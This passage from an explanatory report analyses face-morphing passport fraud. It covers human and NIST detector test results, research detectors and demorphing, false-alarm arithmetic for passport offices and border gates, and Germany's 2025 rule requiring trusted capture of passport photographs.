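People spotted most of the cases in the iMARS survey, so the numbers depend heavily on how good people are at noticing morphs. Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 students to act as passport officers. Each student saw 49 travellers' faces, each beside a photograph in a British passport frame, and decided whether the two showed the same person. Some of the passport photographs were genuine, some showed a different person, and the rest were morphs blended in various proportions. The students, who knew nothing about morphing, accepted 68 per cent of the equal blends, as already mentioned, but only 8 per cent of the photographs of someone else.

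Another 42 students first received a short briefing that showed them how a morph is made and taught them to look for the ghostly outline of a second face. They could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". The briefing brought the figure down to 21 per cent. However, Robertson and colleagues had not retouched their morphs, and a ghostly outline is one of the first things a competent forger would remove.

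In *Face morphing attacks: Investigating detection with humans and computers*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) repeated the group's later training exercise with morphs they had retouched by hand. Forty people tried to pick the morph out of 20 pairs of pictures and learned after each answer whether they were right. They chose correctly 51 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With the unretouched morphs, people had managed 89 per cent. In another test, people who had read a list of tips judged 57 per cent of single photographs correctly, compared with 54 per cent for people who had not, a difference that could easily be chance.

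The group also tested its morphs in person. Forty-seven students approached 1,410 strangers on a university campus, showed each of them one photograph and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The strangers accepted 49 per cent of the morphs. Of the 470 who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like computer manipulation when asked for reasons to reject the picture. After reading the tips, 64 per cent of those who had seen a morph said it was one, but 36 per cent of those who had seen an ordinary photograph of the student also said it was a morph.

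A morph rarely works equally well for both contributors. The experiment included 19 pairs of students who carried the same morph, and in 18 of them strangers accepted it more often from one student than from the other. If a morph convinces 70 per cent of checkers for one contributor and 30 per cent for the other, it will get both the applicant past a clerk and the traveller past a guard only about one time in five. A gang can improve its chances by sending the better-matching contributor to the harder check.

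Professionals are not much better than students at spotting morphs. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested 469 people in more than 40 countries, mostly government staff who check identities for a living. The participants judged 400 pairs of photographs, each made up of a trustworthy image and one that might be a morph. They were right 64 per cent of the time on average, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 99.5 per cent. When 410 of them judged 180 single photographs, the average fell to 59 per cent.

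With unretouched digital pictures, participants missed 39 per cent of the morphs in the paired test and flagged 37 per cent of the genuine photographs. Guards could not stop more than a third of honest travellers, so in practice they must accept most faces that look roughly right and will miss more morphs than the participants did.

The results are harder to apply to a real border because all but 16 of the 400 pairs contained a morph. Una Kelly, in the audience at the 2022 conference, suggested that people would probably do worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the images were morphs. This is plausible, because an officer who has seen thousands of legitimate passports in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be fraudulent.

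### Training or talent

*Securing Identity and Travel Documents Against Fraud* (Ong-de Jong, 2025), a summary of the iMARS project, states that training reduces error rates significantly but gives no figures. The observer study offers some support, as average scores rose from 57.5 per cent over the first hundred pairs to 69.5 per cent over the last hundred. But the platform showed participants their scores as they went, and some may have worked out that nearly every pair contained a morph. The gain could therefore come partly from answering "morph" more often, which would be a poor habit at a real border.

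In the paired test, specialists in comparing faces did better than other staff. They averaged 73 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the case handlers who process passports and visas and 57 per cent for a control group of students. Twelve of the 44 specialists scored above 90 per cent. Longer training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference, so the specialists may have done better because of daily practice or a talent that led them into the job.

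The gain of only 10 per cent that Robertson reported at the May 2026 workshop is hard to reconcile with his 2017 experiment, since both had a baseline of about two-thirds of equal blends accepted. He may have had another study in mind, or there may have been a mix-up, because Godage and colleagues describe the 2017 result as a fall in errors from 32 to 21 per cent. Those two figures should not be subtracted, because 32 per cent is the share of morphs that unwarned students rejected and 21 per cent is the share that warned students accepted. The experiments with retouched morphs are better evidence for expecting little from a short briefing.

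Robertson's 2017 results only partly support his advice to choose officers who are naturally good at recognising faces, known as super-recognisers. Individual students detected between 14 and 100 per cent of morphs that blended two faces equally, so ability clearly varies, but some who matched ordinary photographs perfectly were very poor at spotting morphs. Skill at noticing that two ordinary photographs showed different people correlated modestly with skill at spotting morphs.

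Border guards need this skill because they only have to doubt that a picture shows the traveller, not recognise it as a morph. A passport office clerk has a harder job, because the applicant may have chosen a blend that leans towards their own face, and then the only clue may be a flaw in the image. Super-recognisers therefore seem more useful at borders than in passport offices. Godage and colleagues included 23 super-recognisers in their sample but left those results for a separate study.

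### Lookalikes with unaltered passports

A traveller who resembles a passport holder closely enough can borrow or buy the passport and use it without a morphed photo. On 30 November 2026 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed an undercover investigation into this trade, *Undercover: Britain's People Smugglers*. IBTimes UK's *Migrants Offered Cosmetic Surgery To Match Genuine Passports in UK People-Smuggling Scheme* reports that smugglers allegedly offered a reporter £2,500 for the reporter's own passport, which the programme said could resell for up to £21,000. A smuggler in Liverpool quoted £58,000 for two journeys. The traveller was to fly to Britain and claim asylum on arrival.

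Some smugglers also offered to alter the traveller's face. A clinician in Istanbul quoted about £330 for Botox and fillers to change features such as eyebrow height, and another specialist proposed surgery and injections for nearly £14,000 but could not guarantee that the reporter would pass security checks. An Iranian woman who entered Britain in 2022 said she had had injections to look like the 65-year-old woman in her passport. Tony Smith, a former head of the UK Border Force, had never heard of cosmetic procedures being used this way. These allegations come from one programme and do not establish how often such travellers succeed.

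The Home Office replied that lookalike fraud is a known problem and that a face resembling a passport photograph does not automatically pass biometric screening. The arithmetic in the previous section supports this. If two people's templates have a similarity of 0.3, and a live photograph of one of them scores 0.7 against their own reference, that traveller scores about 0.21 against the other person's unaltered passport, well below a threshold of 0.4. Against a morph of the two, the traveller scores about 0.57 and passes. Botox would have to shift the whole template a long way to have the same effect.

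Human checkers also find lookalikes easier to reject than morphs, as two of the experiments show.

| Photograph in the document | Accepted by unwarned students on screen (Robertson and colleagues) | Accepted by strangers face to face (Kramer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The person presenting it | 91% | 83% |
| An equal blend | 68% | 49% |
| A different, similar-looking person | 8% | 16% |

Smugglers probably accept the worse odds because a lookalike can use an existing passport. Nobody has to persuade a clerk to accept a false portrait, and the owner can report the passport lost afterwards. The gang can also choose the most promising match from the passports it has bought, whereas the experimenters were limited to the volunteers available. Morphing also requires a search for similar faces. Torkar's crime group did this for each client, and Busch told Science Norway that people in Mali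 buy morphed passports belonging to Europeans of about their own age and skin colour.

Trusted capture would stop an applicant from submitting a morph, but it would not stop a lookalike from using a borrowed passport, which contains a genuine photo of its owner. Presentation attack detection would help against neither, even if the lookalike has had surgery. A fingerprint check could expose the user of a morphed or borrowed passport, provided that the chip holds the owner's prints and the border can read them.

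## NIST's continuing test of morph detectors

People are poor at noticing morphs, and in June 2018 NIST opened a test to find out whether software does better. Developers anywhere can enter a detector for free, and NIST publishes new results as entries arrive. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) listed entrants from three universities, in Darmstadt, Bologna and Norway. Companies have since entered too, and NIST's log for 2025 and 2026 lists the German security company secunet and Vision-Box, which makes border gates.

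### Withheld pictures and three tiers of morphs

NIST runs each detector on its own computers, using pictures the developers have never had. The software gives each picture a suspicion score between 0 and 1. NIST sets each detector's threshold so that they all flag the same share of genuine photographs, then counts the morphs that score too low to be flagged. In 2020 the genuine photographs were about a million police mugshots and 870,000 visa portraits, enough to measure false-alarm rates well below 1 per cent.

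NIST excludes pictures that a detector cannot process from both error rates and lists them separately. A passport office would have to examine these pictures by hand, so its workload would be somewhat larger than an estimate based on the false-alarm rate alone.

The morphs come in three tiers of quality. The table gives the numbers in the July 2020 edition.

| Tier | Origin of the morphs | Visible flaws | Number in 2020 |
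|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public websites and free apps | Many | 1,183 |
| 2 | Automated methods from academic research | Varies | Nine main sets of 171 to 12,752 |
| 3 | Mostly commercial tools and work by hand | Very few | 492 in three sets |

The most dangerous tier was by far the smallest, because careful morphs take time to make. *CITeR High-Quality Morph Datasets*, by Nasrabadi, Dawson and colleagues, describes an American project to build larger withheld sets of this kind, using pictures that people have checked and retouched. NIST also adds new methods as they appear. According to Biometric Update, recent additions include two that use diffusion models.

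NIST tests both single-image detection and differential detection, in which the software also receives a trusted photograph. A newer track tests demorphing, which means recovering pictures of the original people from a morph.

### Results in 2020 and since

In 2020 the single-image detectors generally missed more than 88 per cent of the morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Even the best entry missed 99 per cent of the crude morphs from a public website, although anyone could see the flaws. Bologna's detector missed only 5 per cent of the morphs made with a method that Bologna's own researchers had devised, but it missed practically all the website morphs.

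Differential detectors also missed most morphs when only 1 per cent of genuine photographs could raise a false alarm. When Ngan and her colleagues increased that limit to 10 per cent, a detector from Darmstadt missed at most 16 per cent of the morphs in each of six sets. No border agency could stop a tenth of its travellers, but the result showed that having a second photograph for comparison helps.

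By August 2025 the best detectors had improved greatly. NIST reported that single-image detectors could catch up to 100 per cent of morphs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate when trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the share could fall well below 40 per cent. The best differential detectors caught between 72 and 90 per cent, whether or not the morphing software was publicly available. In May 2026 Mei Ngan said that a leading differential detector currently caught 72 per cent at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

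Vendors quote results from the categories that suit them. secunet says its differential detector caught 82 per cent of handmade, high-quality morphs at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, and 94 per cent at about 4 per cent. The figures are consistent with NIST's range, but they come from a category that had only 323 morphs in 2020. With so few, chance alone could move the result by four percentage points either way.

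NIST's summary table, last updated on 9 January 2026 with a new secunet entry, uses a stricter setting, giving the share of morphs each detector misses when it flags only 0.3 per cent of genuine photographs. To lower that rate from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, the testers must raise the threshold, so the detector also misses every morph that scored between the old threshold and the new one. A vendor's figure at the 4 per cent setting is therefore not directly comparable with those in NIST's table.

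### Why unfamiliar morphs defeat single-image detection

A single-image detector can use only traces in the picture, such as the double edges left by ordinary blending. Generative models leave subtler regularities in the fine texture. Developers train a neural network on thousands of genuine photographs and thousands of morphs until it separates the two groups.

Training rewards any difference that separates morphs from genuine photos, including quirks of the software that made those particular morphs. If every morph in the training set has slightly blurred eyebrows, the detector learns to treat blurred eyebrows as evidence of morphing. It then misses morphs made by a new method that draws sharp eyebrows. Bologna's 2020 entry showed this pattern, and Ngan and Grother (2025) describe the same weakness in later detectors in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*.

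Printing, scanning and shrinking a photograph also affect detection, because they change its texture. In 2020 NIST printed and scanned some photographs, as happens with paper passport applications. Most detectors then classified nearly every picture as a morph, including the genuine ones. Bologna's detector missed more morphs after scanning. NIST put the increase at 49 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points. The scanned set contained only 61 morphs.

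Compression also affects detectors. In *Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression*, Marriott (2025) tested a single-image detector from Idemia on portraits reduced to as little as 1,100 bytes, small enough for a printed QR code. Heavy compression made the detector flag more genuine pictures as morphs, while light compression did not increase the share of morphs missed. Marriott advises against files smaller than about 20 kilobytes, and would put a face in a QR code only if the issuing authority had captured the picture securely.

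Resolution has a similar effect. At a fixed threshold, some of the 2020 detectors raised fewer false alarms on higher-resolution photographs but missed more morphs. An office that uses a threshold set on laboratory photographs could therefore get a different balance of errors on the photographs it receives, so it would have to set the threshold on a sample of real applications.

Differential detection avoids much of this trouble because it mostly relies on identity. The detector usually builds on a face recogniser and compares the template of the suspect photograph with that of the trusted one. In the earlier midpoint calculation, a live photograph that would score 0.7 against its owner's true portrait scores only about 0.5 against an ideal morph. The calculation does not depend on which software made the morph, so differential results are steadier across morphing methods.

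Other things besides morphing, such as ageing, can lower the score. An honest traveller with a nine-year-old portrait may also score 0.5, so a detector that used the score alone would confuse ageing with morphing. One established approach passes the whole difference between the two templates to a classifier, because ageing and a second person's features should change a template in different ways, even when they lower the score equally.

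*Face Re-morphing* describes another method, which blends the document photograph with the live one and measures how much closer the blend is to the live photograph than the document photograph was. In the idealised calculation, a morph scores 0.71 against a perfect live photograph of one contributor. Blending the morph with that photograph gives a template halfway between them, which scores 0.92, a rise of 0.21. If the document photograph already matched the live one perfectly, the score would stay at 1.

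The case for the method depends on the change staying near zero for any honest traveller, which is doubtful. If ageing had lowered an honest traveller's score to 0.71, the same geometry would raise it to 0.92 after blending, exactly as for the morph. The cue can therefore add information only if real recognisers treat a blend of one person's photographs differently from the ideal case. Results were favourable on some sets of morphs, but the experiments used just 102 genuine pairs in one collection and 400 in the other.

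### Two research detectors from 2026

To avoid depending on known morphing software, a detector can be trained only on genuine photographs and flag whatever departs from them. Researchers call this one-class training. *SRL-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) applies it to the fine structure of the picture.

The method splits a photograph into patterns of different fineness, from broad shading to the smallest details. In natural photographs, these patterns weaken in a regular way as they get finer. The software fits that trend for each picture and subtracts it, leaving a remainder where traces of blending tend to show. It then sorts the remainder into rings of equal fineness, combines the rings into a coarse, a middle and a fine band, and reduces the three bands to one number. The numbers for genuine photographs should cluster together, with those for morphs falling outside the cluster.

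Paulo and his colleagues measured their detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the missed-attack and false-alarm rates are the same. It averaged 4.76 per cent across nine sets of morphs, compared with 14.27 and 23.58 per cent for two earlier one-class detectors. The detector separated one set of diffusion morphs perfectly.

The average conceals large differences. For one morphing method, the error rate was 16.5 per cent when the morphs came from one collection of portraits and 0.1 per cent when they came from another. Since the method was the same in both cases, the source photographs must account for much of the difference. A detector trained only on genuine photographs is thus still sensitive to what kind of genuine photographs it meets. (The training faces were themselves computer-generated, which may have made this worse.)

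Another detector in the same comparison averaged 1.03 per cent. Its developers also train it without ready-made morphs, but they add artificial traces of morphing to genuine photographs. Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana, whose team developed the approach, presented it at the May 2026 workshop, and Biometric Update reports that it made detectors more robust to high-quality morphs. On these figures, imitating the traces works better than ignoring them, at least while new morphs leave traces similar to those of older ones.

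In *R-FLoRA*, Ramachandra (2026) starts from a foundation model, a large network already trained on very many captioned pictures. He leaves its original parameters fixed and trains only 9.3 million additional ones, about 2 per cent of the total. A simple filter picks out abrupt changes in brightness in each small square of the portrait. The strength of these changes determines how much the added parameters alter the network's processing of that portrait. Without the filter, the equal error rate in a development test rose from 4.9 to 15.8 per cent.

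Ramachandra trained the detector on one collection of portraits, tuned it on another and tested it on two more.

| Training collection | Test collection | Equal error rate | False alarms when 1% of morphs pass | False alarms when 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 766 people | A (102 genuine photographs) | 7.1% | 18% | 4% |
| 766 people | B (498 genuine photographs) | 15.3% | 43% | 21% |
| 150 people | A | 4.0% | 17% | 3% |
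| 150 people | B | 20.2% | 56% | 31% |

The detector had a lower equal error rate than nine others in every row, but all of its error rates are too high for a passport office. The test was also easier than it looks, because all four collections contain the same seven kinds of morph. The detector was therefore tested on unfamiliar people and cameras but not on unfamiliar morphing methods, so the results do not show progress on the weakness that NIST found. Image quality also remained a problem, as moderate blurring raised the lowest equal error rate in the table from 4 to 23 per cent.

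Published figures for the same detector can also conflict. Both papers test MADation, an earlier adaptation of a foundation model, on morphs of the portraits in collection A. Paulo and colleagues report equal error rates between 1.5 and 28 per cent, depending on the kind of morph. In Ramachandra's tests it averaged 50 per cent, no better than guessing, after one of two rounds of training, and 31 per cent after the other. The training pictures differed, as did some of the morphs. Neither paper gives much indication of how MADation would perform in an office.

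Small collections also limit what such experiments can show. With 102 genuine photographs, a single false alarm is a rate of about 1 per cent, so nobody can use them to test a detector at NIST's false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. This is the main reason to give NIST's results more weight than those of any single laboratory.

### Recovering the hidden contributor

Demorphing tries to identify the other person in a morph, which detection does not do. The simplest version needs a trusted photograph of one contributor. Suppose again that the first contributor's template is (1, 0), the second's is (0, 1) and the morph is their average, (0.5, 0.5). Doubling the morph and subtracting the first contributor's template gives (0, 1), the second contributor's template. If the document photograph is genuine, the same operation gives the traveller's own template. A demorphed face that no longer resembles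 the traveller is a sign of a morph, and it may also show who the other contributor is.

Real morphs are seldom exact averages. If the first contributor makes up 70 per cent of the blend, the subtraction gives (0.4, 0.6), which is still a mixture of the two faces. Researchers therefore try several proportions or train a generative model to separate the faces. At the May 2026 workshop, Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente presented a generative model that his team had trained on real and synthetic faces.

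Recovering both people from the morph alone is harder, because many pairs of faces have the same average. The templates (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) also average to (0.5, 0.5), so the average alone is not enough to tell which pair was used. The software needs some knowledge of what real faces look like.

Shukla and Ross (2026), in *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models*, take that knowledge from a language model that also accepts pictures. They feed it the morph and use the numbers from its middle layers, which encode features such as hair and face shape, to guide a diffusion model. The diffusion model generates both faces together, so that each depends on the other. Unlike some earlier methods, this one does not require the people in the test to appear in the training pictures.

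Shukla and Ross restored more than 96 per cent of faces from ordinary blended morphs well enough for a recogniser to match them to the true contributors at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent. On morphs from a generative model, their method beat the next-best one by seven percentage points.

That false match rate is suitable for comparing two pictures but far too lax for finding an unknown accomplice. In a file of 50 million passport portraits, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 50,000 chance matches for each reconstructed face. An investigator could use the face to check a named suspect, or could search the file with a much stricter threshold, which may miss the accomplice. Software built to return two faces will presumably return two even for an honest applicant's photograph, so an office needs good evidence of a morph before it treats either face as a lead.

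### A hundred morphs in a million applications

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when morphs are rare. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications in a year, 100 of which contain morphs. Its detector, like the one Ngan described, catches 72 per cent of morphs and flags 1 per cent of genuine photographs. It finds 72 morphs and misses 28, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine photographs. Reviewers therefore have 10,071 applications to examine, and only about one in 140 contains a morph.

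The next table shows the same calculation for other published results. The last two rows use the best and worst results NIST reports for single-image detectors.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Morphs caught of 100 | Genuine photographs flagged | Flagged applications per morph caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngan's differential example | 1% | 72 | 9,999 | 140 |
| secunet, handmade morphs | About 1% | 82 | About 10,000 | 123 |
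| secunet, handmade morphs | About 4% | 94 | About 40,000 | 426 |
| Single-image, familiar software | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 101 |
| Single-image, unfamiliar software | 1% | Under 40 | 9,999 | Over 250 |

With secunet's detector, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 4 per cent catches 12 more morphs and adds 30,000 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes and how much harm a morphed passport can do. At NIST's 0.3 per cent, the office would have about 3,000 false alarms but miss more morphs than at 1 per cent.

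If there were only ten morphs instead of 100, the detector would catch about seven and still raise 10,000 false alarms.

If each review took ten minutes, 10,071 reviews would take about 1,680 hours, roughly one employee's working year. An office that processes a million passports could staff that, but it may lack reviewers who can tell the 72 correct alarms from the false ones. Reviewers who did only as well as the participants in the Norwegian-led study of observers, and judged only by eye, would dismiss 28 of the 72 morphs and accuse about 3,700 honest applicants.

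An alarm is more useful in combination with other evidence. Before an alarm, the odds against a given application containing a morph are 9,999 to 1. The detector flags morphs 72 times as often as genuine photographs, so an alarm shortens the odds to about 139 to 1. If the office also saw an independent warning sign that is 50 times as common among morphed applications as among honest ones, the odds would fall below 3 to 1, and more than a quarter of such applications would contain a morph. In Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks*, the conference speaker Neisse makes the same argument for border guards, who can combine a detector's result with other risk signals even if its error rates look too high. The calculation works only if the signals are independent. If two detectors react to the same scanning fault, combining their alarms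 counts one piece of evidence twice.

### What NIST advises after an alarm

Ngan and Grother let each agency choose its threshold according to its own estimate of risk. Besides the passport office that limits alarms to what its reviewers can handle, they describe a service that enrols people remotely. The remote service faces more risk, so it can set a low threshold and send everyone the software flags to a staffed office for a new photograph. That is reasonable only where most people live within reach of such an office.

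They also suggest that a gate could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take portraits in person. If 6,000 of a gate's 10,000 daily travellers held such passports, false alarms at a 1 per cent rate would drop from 100 a day to 40. But passports issued before a country began taking portraits in person stay valid for years, so the gate should also check the date of issue.

When a single-image detector flags an application, the reviewer looks for visible flaws in the photograph and checks whether information stored in the image file, such as the date or location, fits the applicant's account. Renewals offer better evidence, because the office can retrieve every earlier portrait of the applicant and run differential detection and ordinary face comparison against each. If doubt remains, Ngan and Grother advise rejecting the application, keeping the documents as evidence, and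 asking for a photograph from a trusted source, if possible one taken in person.

Using old portraits this way has a weakness that the guidance does not discuss. Differential detection assumes that one photograph is genuine, but the earlier portrait may also have been taken without supervision. If a previous application contained a morph of the same two people, a new morph would match it well and raise no alarm. An earlier portrait is more trustworthy if the office's own staff took it.

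The office can also search the new photograph against everyone on file. Ngan and Grother describe what should come back.

| Application | Genuine photograph | Morph |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | The applicant's earlier portraits, with very high scores | Earlier portraits of either or both contributors, with high but reduced scores |
| First passport | Nobody, or strangers with very low scores | The other contributor, if on file, with high but reduced scores |

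A search could expose a morph in a first application, when the office has no earlier portraits of the applicant to compare. Many offices already own a search system, so it need not cost much. But reduced scores also occur when a sibling is on file or the applicant has aged, so the office needs to know what scores its own system normally gives. The Council of Europe's guidelines are another reason to limit such searches to applications that have raised an alarm.

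A border officer can gather new evidence within minutes. When a differential morph detector raises an alarm, Ngan and Grother recommend sending the traveller to a second inspection and taking a better live photograph. The officer looks for permanent features, such as scars, moles and the shape of the ears, that appear in only one of the two pictures. The software then compares the passport portrait with the new photograph.

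In the idealised calculation, a better photograph helps because it raises an honest traveller's score more than a morph user's. An honest traveller who scored 0.7 in poor light may score 0.9 in good light, while a morph user's score rises only from about 0.5 to 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.71 with any photograph. A score that stays low despite a good photograph is therefore evidence of a morph if the passport was issued recently, but weaker evidence if it is nearly ten years old. Fingerprints or iris images, where the passport contains them, allow a more confident decision because officials usually collect them in person.

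### Trials in the background

At the May 2026 workshop, Ngan suggested that agencies start cautiously by running detectors "behind the scenes", without stopping anyone, and investigating later whether the flagged pictures were morphs. Agencies would then learn how often the software raises alarms on pictures from their own passports and cameras, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

A trial like this works only if someone investigates the alarms, because the number of alarms is almost useless for estimating the number of morphs. In the example of a million applications, the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 100 from one year to the next, which is more than the 72 morphs the detector catches. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would hide the morphs even more. By the time investigators confirm a morph, its user has already crossed the border, but the investigators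 can then cancel the passport and look for others from the same source.

Confirming a suspected morph may be impossible. Prince, in *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs found apparent morphs among photographs that visa applicants had sent by phone, but could not be certain because it had no original pictures of the people involved. An agency planning a trial should therefore decide in advance which holders of suspected morphs it can invite for a new photograph.

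### Passport offices, gates and the first purchases

Gates are the better place to use today's detectors. They take a live photograph of every traveller, which allows differential detection, and an officer nearby can resolve a false alarm quickly. A detector that catches 72 per cent of morphs would also make a smuggling business like the Slovenian one much riskier, because clients who travel in groups give the detector several chances to catch a morph. If four people on one flight carried morphs and the detector's errors were independent, it would miss all four less than 1 per cent of the time.

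However, the gate's photograph may be of lower quality than those in the tests. In 2020 NIST compared several sets of morphs with second photographs of portrait quality, whereas travellers at a gate are often moving and badly lit. Some gates record short videos, from which software can discard the poorer frames. A 2026 competition for detectors that use video attracted 24 valid entries with promising results, but Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna, a speaker at its workshop, said the field needs larger test collections.

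Passport offices have a harder task. They can use differential detection for renewals if they trust the earlier portraits. For first applications they have only single-image detection, which can catch amateurs but is least reliable against the newest morphs, the ones a well-funded gang would choose. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that the best detectors are approaching 2 per cent for both kinds of error on low-quality morphs, a level that experts consider workable. An office could reasonably install one as a filter, but a clean result should not count as proof that a photograph is genuine. Ngan and Grother give priority to trusted capture, which keeps morphs out.

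The EU has put around 20 million euros into three research projects on morphing, including iMARS. Two further projects, both described in Biometric Update's *EU research projects target face morph attacks threatening border, identity systems*, are now bringing detection closer to use. One of them, EINSTEIN, has built a demonstration website for passport renewals that checks the quality of the new portrait and combines several differential detectors. The team rates it at level 6 on the usual nine-level scale of technological readiness, meaning it has been shown to work in realistic conditions. EINSTEIN's funding runs out at the end of 2026.

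SafeTravellers aims to move identity checks to before the journey, and has run pilots at land borders, seaports and airports and on railways. Its morph detector has two branches because ordinary blends leave local flaws, while generated morphs tend to have flaws across the whole picture. The pilots covered the whole travel system, so they do not show how well the detector performs at a border.

Jonathan Boyle of the University of Reading, who presented EINSTEIN, also pointed out that hardly any tools explain why a differential detector raised an alarm, yet an officer may have to justify a refusal in court. Demorphing could help, because a judge can look at the reconstructed face. But a generative model produces that face, and a defence lawyer would be right to ask how often the model generates a second person who was not in the original photo.

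According to Biometric Update's *Paravision confirms passport photo, deepfake detection role in State Department contract*, the US State Department awarded Paravision a contract in September 2026 worth up to 6.5 million dollars over five years. The software will check passport and visa photographs against international standards and look for manipulated or AI-generated images. The announcement does not mention morphs, and the independent results that Paravision cites come from tests of face recognition and presentation attack detection, neither of which measures how many morphs a detector misses in submitted photographs. The State Department has paid for some of the pictures in NIST's morph test, so it is well placed to ask for that figure.

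## Germany's 2025 rule on passport photographs

Germany no longer accepts passport photographs supplied by applicants, the kind of picture that the State Department's new software will examine. Since 1 May 2025, its passport offices have accepted a portrait only if the office's own equipment took it or a registered photographer sent it over a secured channel. Both are forms of trusted capture, and specialists call the stricter form, in which the authority photographs the applicant on the spot, live enrolment.

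### How morphing got into the passport law

In January 2020, little more than a year after Peng! obtained its passport, the German government announced live enrolment for all applicants, who would have to take their pictures at the office under staff supervision, according to *Laws against morphing* (2020). By August it had dropped this plan. In the bill it sent to parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen Dokumentenwesen* (2020), the government acknowledged that taking every picture at an office would be the most secure option, but rejected it because of the economic consequences for photo shops.

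In the bill, the government assumed 11 million new passports and identity cards a year and an average price of 10 euros for a photographer's portrait. On those figures, photographers could lose up to about 110 million euros a year if offices took every picture. The government expected offices to take about half under the rule it chose, which could still cost photographers about 55 million euros a year.

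Morphing was the first reason given for the bill. The government argued that a portrait matching a second person threatens the core purpose of a passport, and that nobody could reliably check photographs for such editing, especially after printing and scanning. NIST's results from July 2020 supported the second point, since scanning had made most detectors flag nearly every picture. Christoph Busch gave evidence on the danger of morphing to a parliamentary committee that autumn, according to *New passport law to prevent manipulation* (2020), a notice from his research centre, ATHENE.

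The second reason for the rule was poor photographs. In some municipalities, up to 60 per cent of submitted portraits failed the biometric requirements, and the offices accepted them anyway. A bad portrait lowers an honest traveller's match score at every gate for years, which was a reason to change the system even without morphing.

The Bundestag passed the bill on 5 November 2020, and the Bundesrat (2020), the chamber that represents the states, consented on 27 November. The provisions on photographs did not take effect until 1 May 2025.

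### What applicants may bring

The amended Passport Act lets applicants have their photograph taken by a photographer or, if the passport office has the equipment, at the office. The municipality of Stockstadt (2025) says it no longer accepts photographs people take themselves or pictures from photo apps or booths outside the offices. A print from a professional studio is no longer enough either. The rule also covers identity cards and electronic residence permits.

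A clerk who doubts the identity of the person in the photograph, or suspects forbidden editing, can require a new one to be taken in front of staff. This power matters most for studio photographs, because no official saw them being taken.

heise online's *Digital photos only* reports that local authorities could accept paper photographs in exceptional cases until 31 July 2025. The interior ministry did not want people who had unknowingly bought a print in April to pay twice, so an office that took a new picture had to waive its fee. German missions abroad normally photograph applicants themselves but may accept paper in exceptional cases. The ministry still issues a photo template, the *Lichtbild-Schablone*, for judging paper pictures where the law does not require digital ones or in other exceptional cases.

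These exceptions probably account for few documents, but fraudsters can look for them. An office that still accepts a print should therefore examine it more closely than it did when everybody brought one.

### From the studio to the passport office

The ministry described the photographer's route in a June 2023 draft, *Verordnung zur Änderung der Personalausweisverordnung, der Passverordnung, der Aufenthaltsverordnung sowie weiterer Vorschriften* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2023), and issued the regulation that October. The route has several steps, each of which stops a different kind of fraud.

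Photographers first register with a cloud provider. They must show that they run a photography business, for example with a trade registration or a tax office's confirmation that they work freelance. They also prove their identity with an electronic identity card or an equivalent that meets the EU's highest assurance level. This prevents an applicant from posing anonymously as a studio, but it does not establish that the photographer is honest. The ministry considered asking whether there were security concerns about each applicant but decided against it to avoid placing photographers under general suspicion.

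Everyone in the studio who uploads pictures must register individually and identify themselves again before each upload, so a stolen password is not enough to upload one. The provider permanently attaches that person's pseudonym to the picture.

The software then encrypts the picture so that the cloud provider cannot read it, and nobody can swap it on the way to the passport office. But the protection begins only when the photographer uploads the file. Before then, a dishonest photographer, or malicious software on an honest one's computer, could replace the picture with a morph, which the encryption would protect as well as it protects a genuine portrait.

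After the upload, the photographer gives the applicant a printed code, according to the city of Dresden's guide for photographers. The office scans the code and downloads the picture. The main improvement on the old system is that the applicant never handles the file, so they cannot submit a morph on paper or on a phone.

The clerk still has to compare the downloaded portrait with the applicant. This should expose someone who brings a code for a picture of a different person, but it will rarely expose a morph weighted towards the applicant, so it is a weak defence against a corrupt photographer.

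Bribery is a real possibility, because the group in the Slovenian case charged 15,000 to 30,000 euros a passport, while a studio earns about ten euros for an ordinary portrait. The record photographers leave should deter them. The passport office enters the photographer's pseudonym in its register, and the cloud provider must reveal the person behind it if specific facts suggest that someone produced the picture improperly. A Bundesrat text (2023) requires the provider to keep that person's details for ten years and six months after sending a picture used for a passport, slightly longer than the passport is valid. Under the ministry's draft, anyone found to have sent manipulated pictures also loses access to the system.

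This deterrent works only if somebody notices the morph. Once a border officer finds one, investigators can identify the photographer and look for the photographer's other pictures. Passport offices could help find morphs by photographing a random sample of applicants who arrive with a studio's code and comparing the two pictures. But the law lets a clerk insist on a new photograph only when there is doubt or suspicion, so random checks would probably have to be voluntary or wait for an amendment.

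### Cameras at the office

A clerk who takes the picture at the desk sees the face and the camera at the same time, so the applicant cannot substitute anything. Rules about photographers cannot remove the remaining risk, which is a corrupt clerk.

Self-service terminals are less secure. One local authority's notice, *Digitales Passbild erforderlich*, says applicants can use a booth in the waiting area just before their appointment or a day or two earlier. If nobody watches this public booth, somebody could show it a printed or displayed morph, as Ngan and Grother warn, and the office's own equipment would record the resulting picture as trusted.

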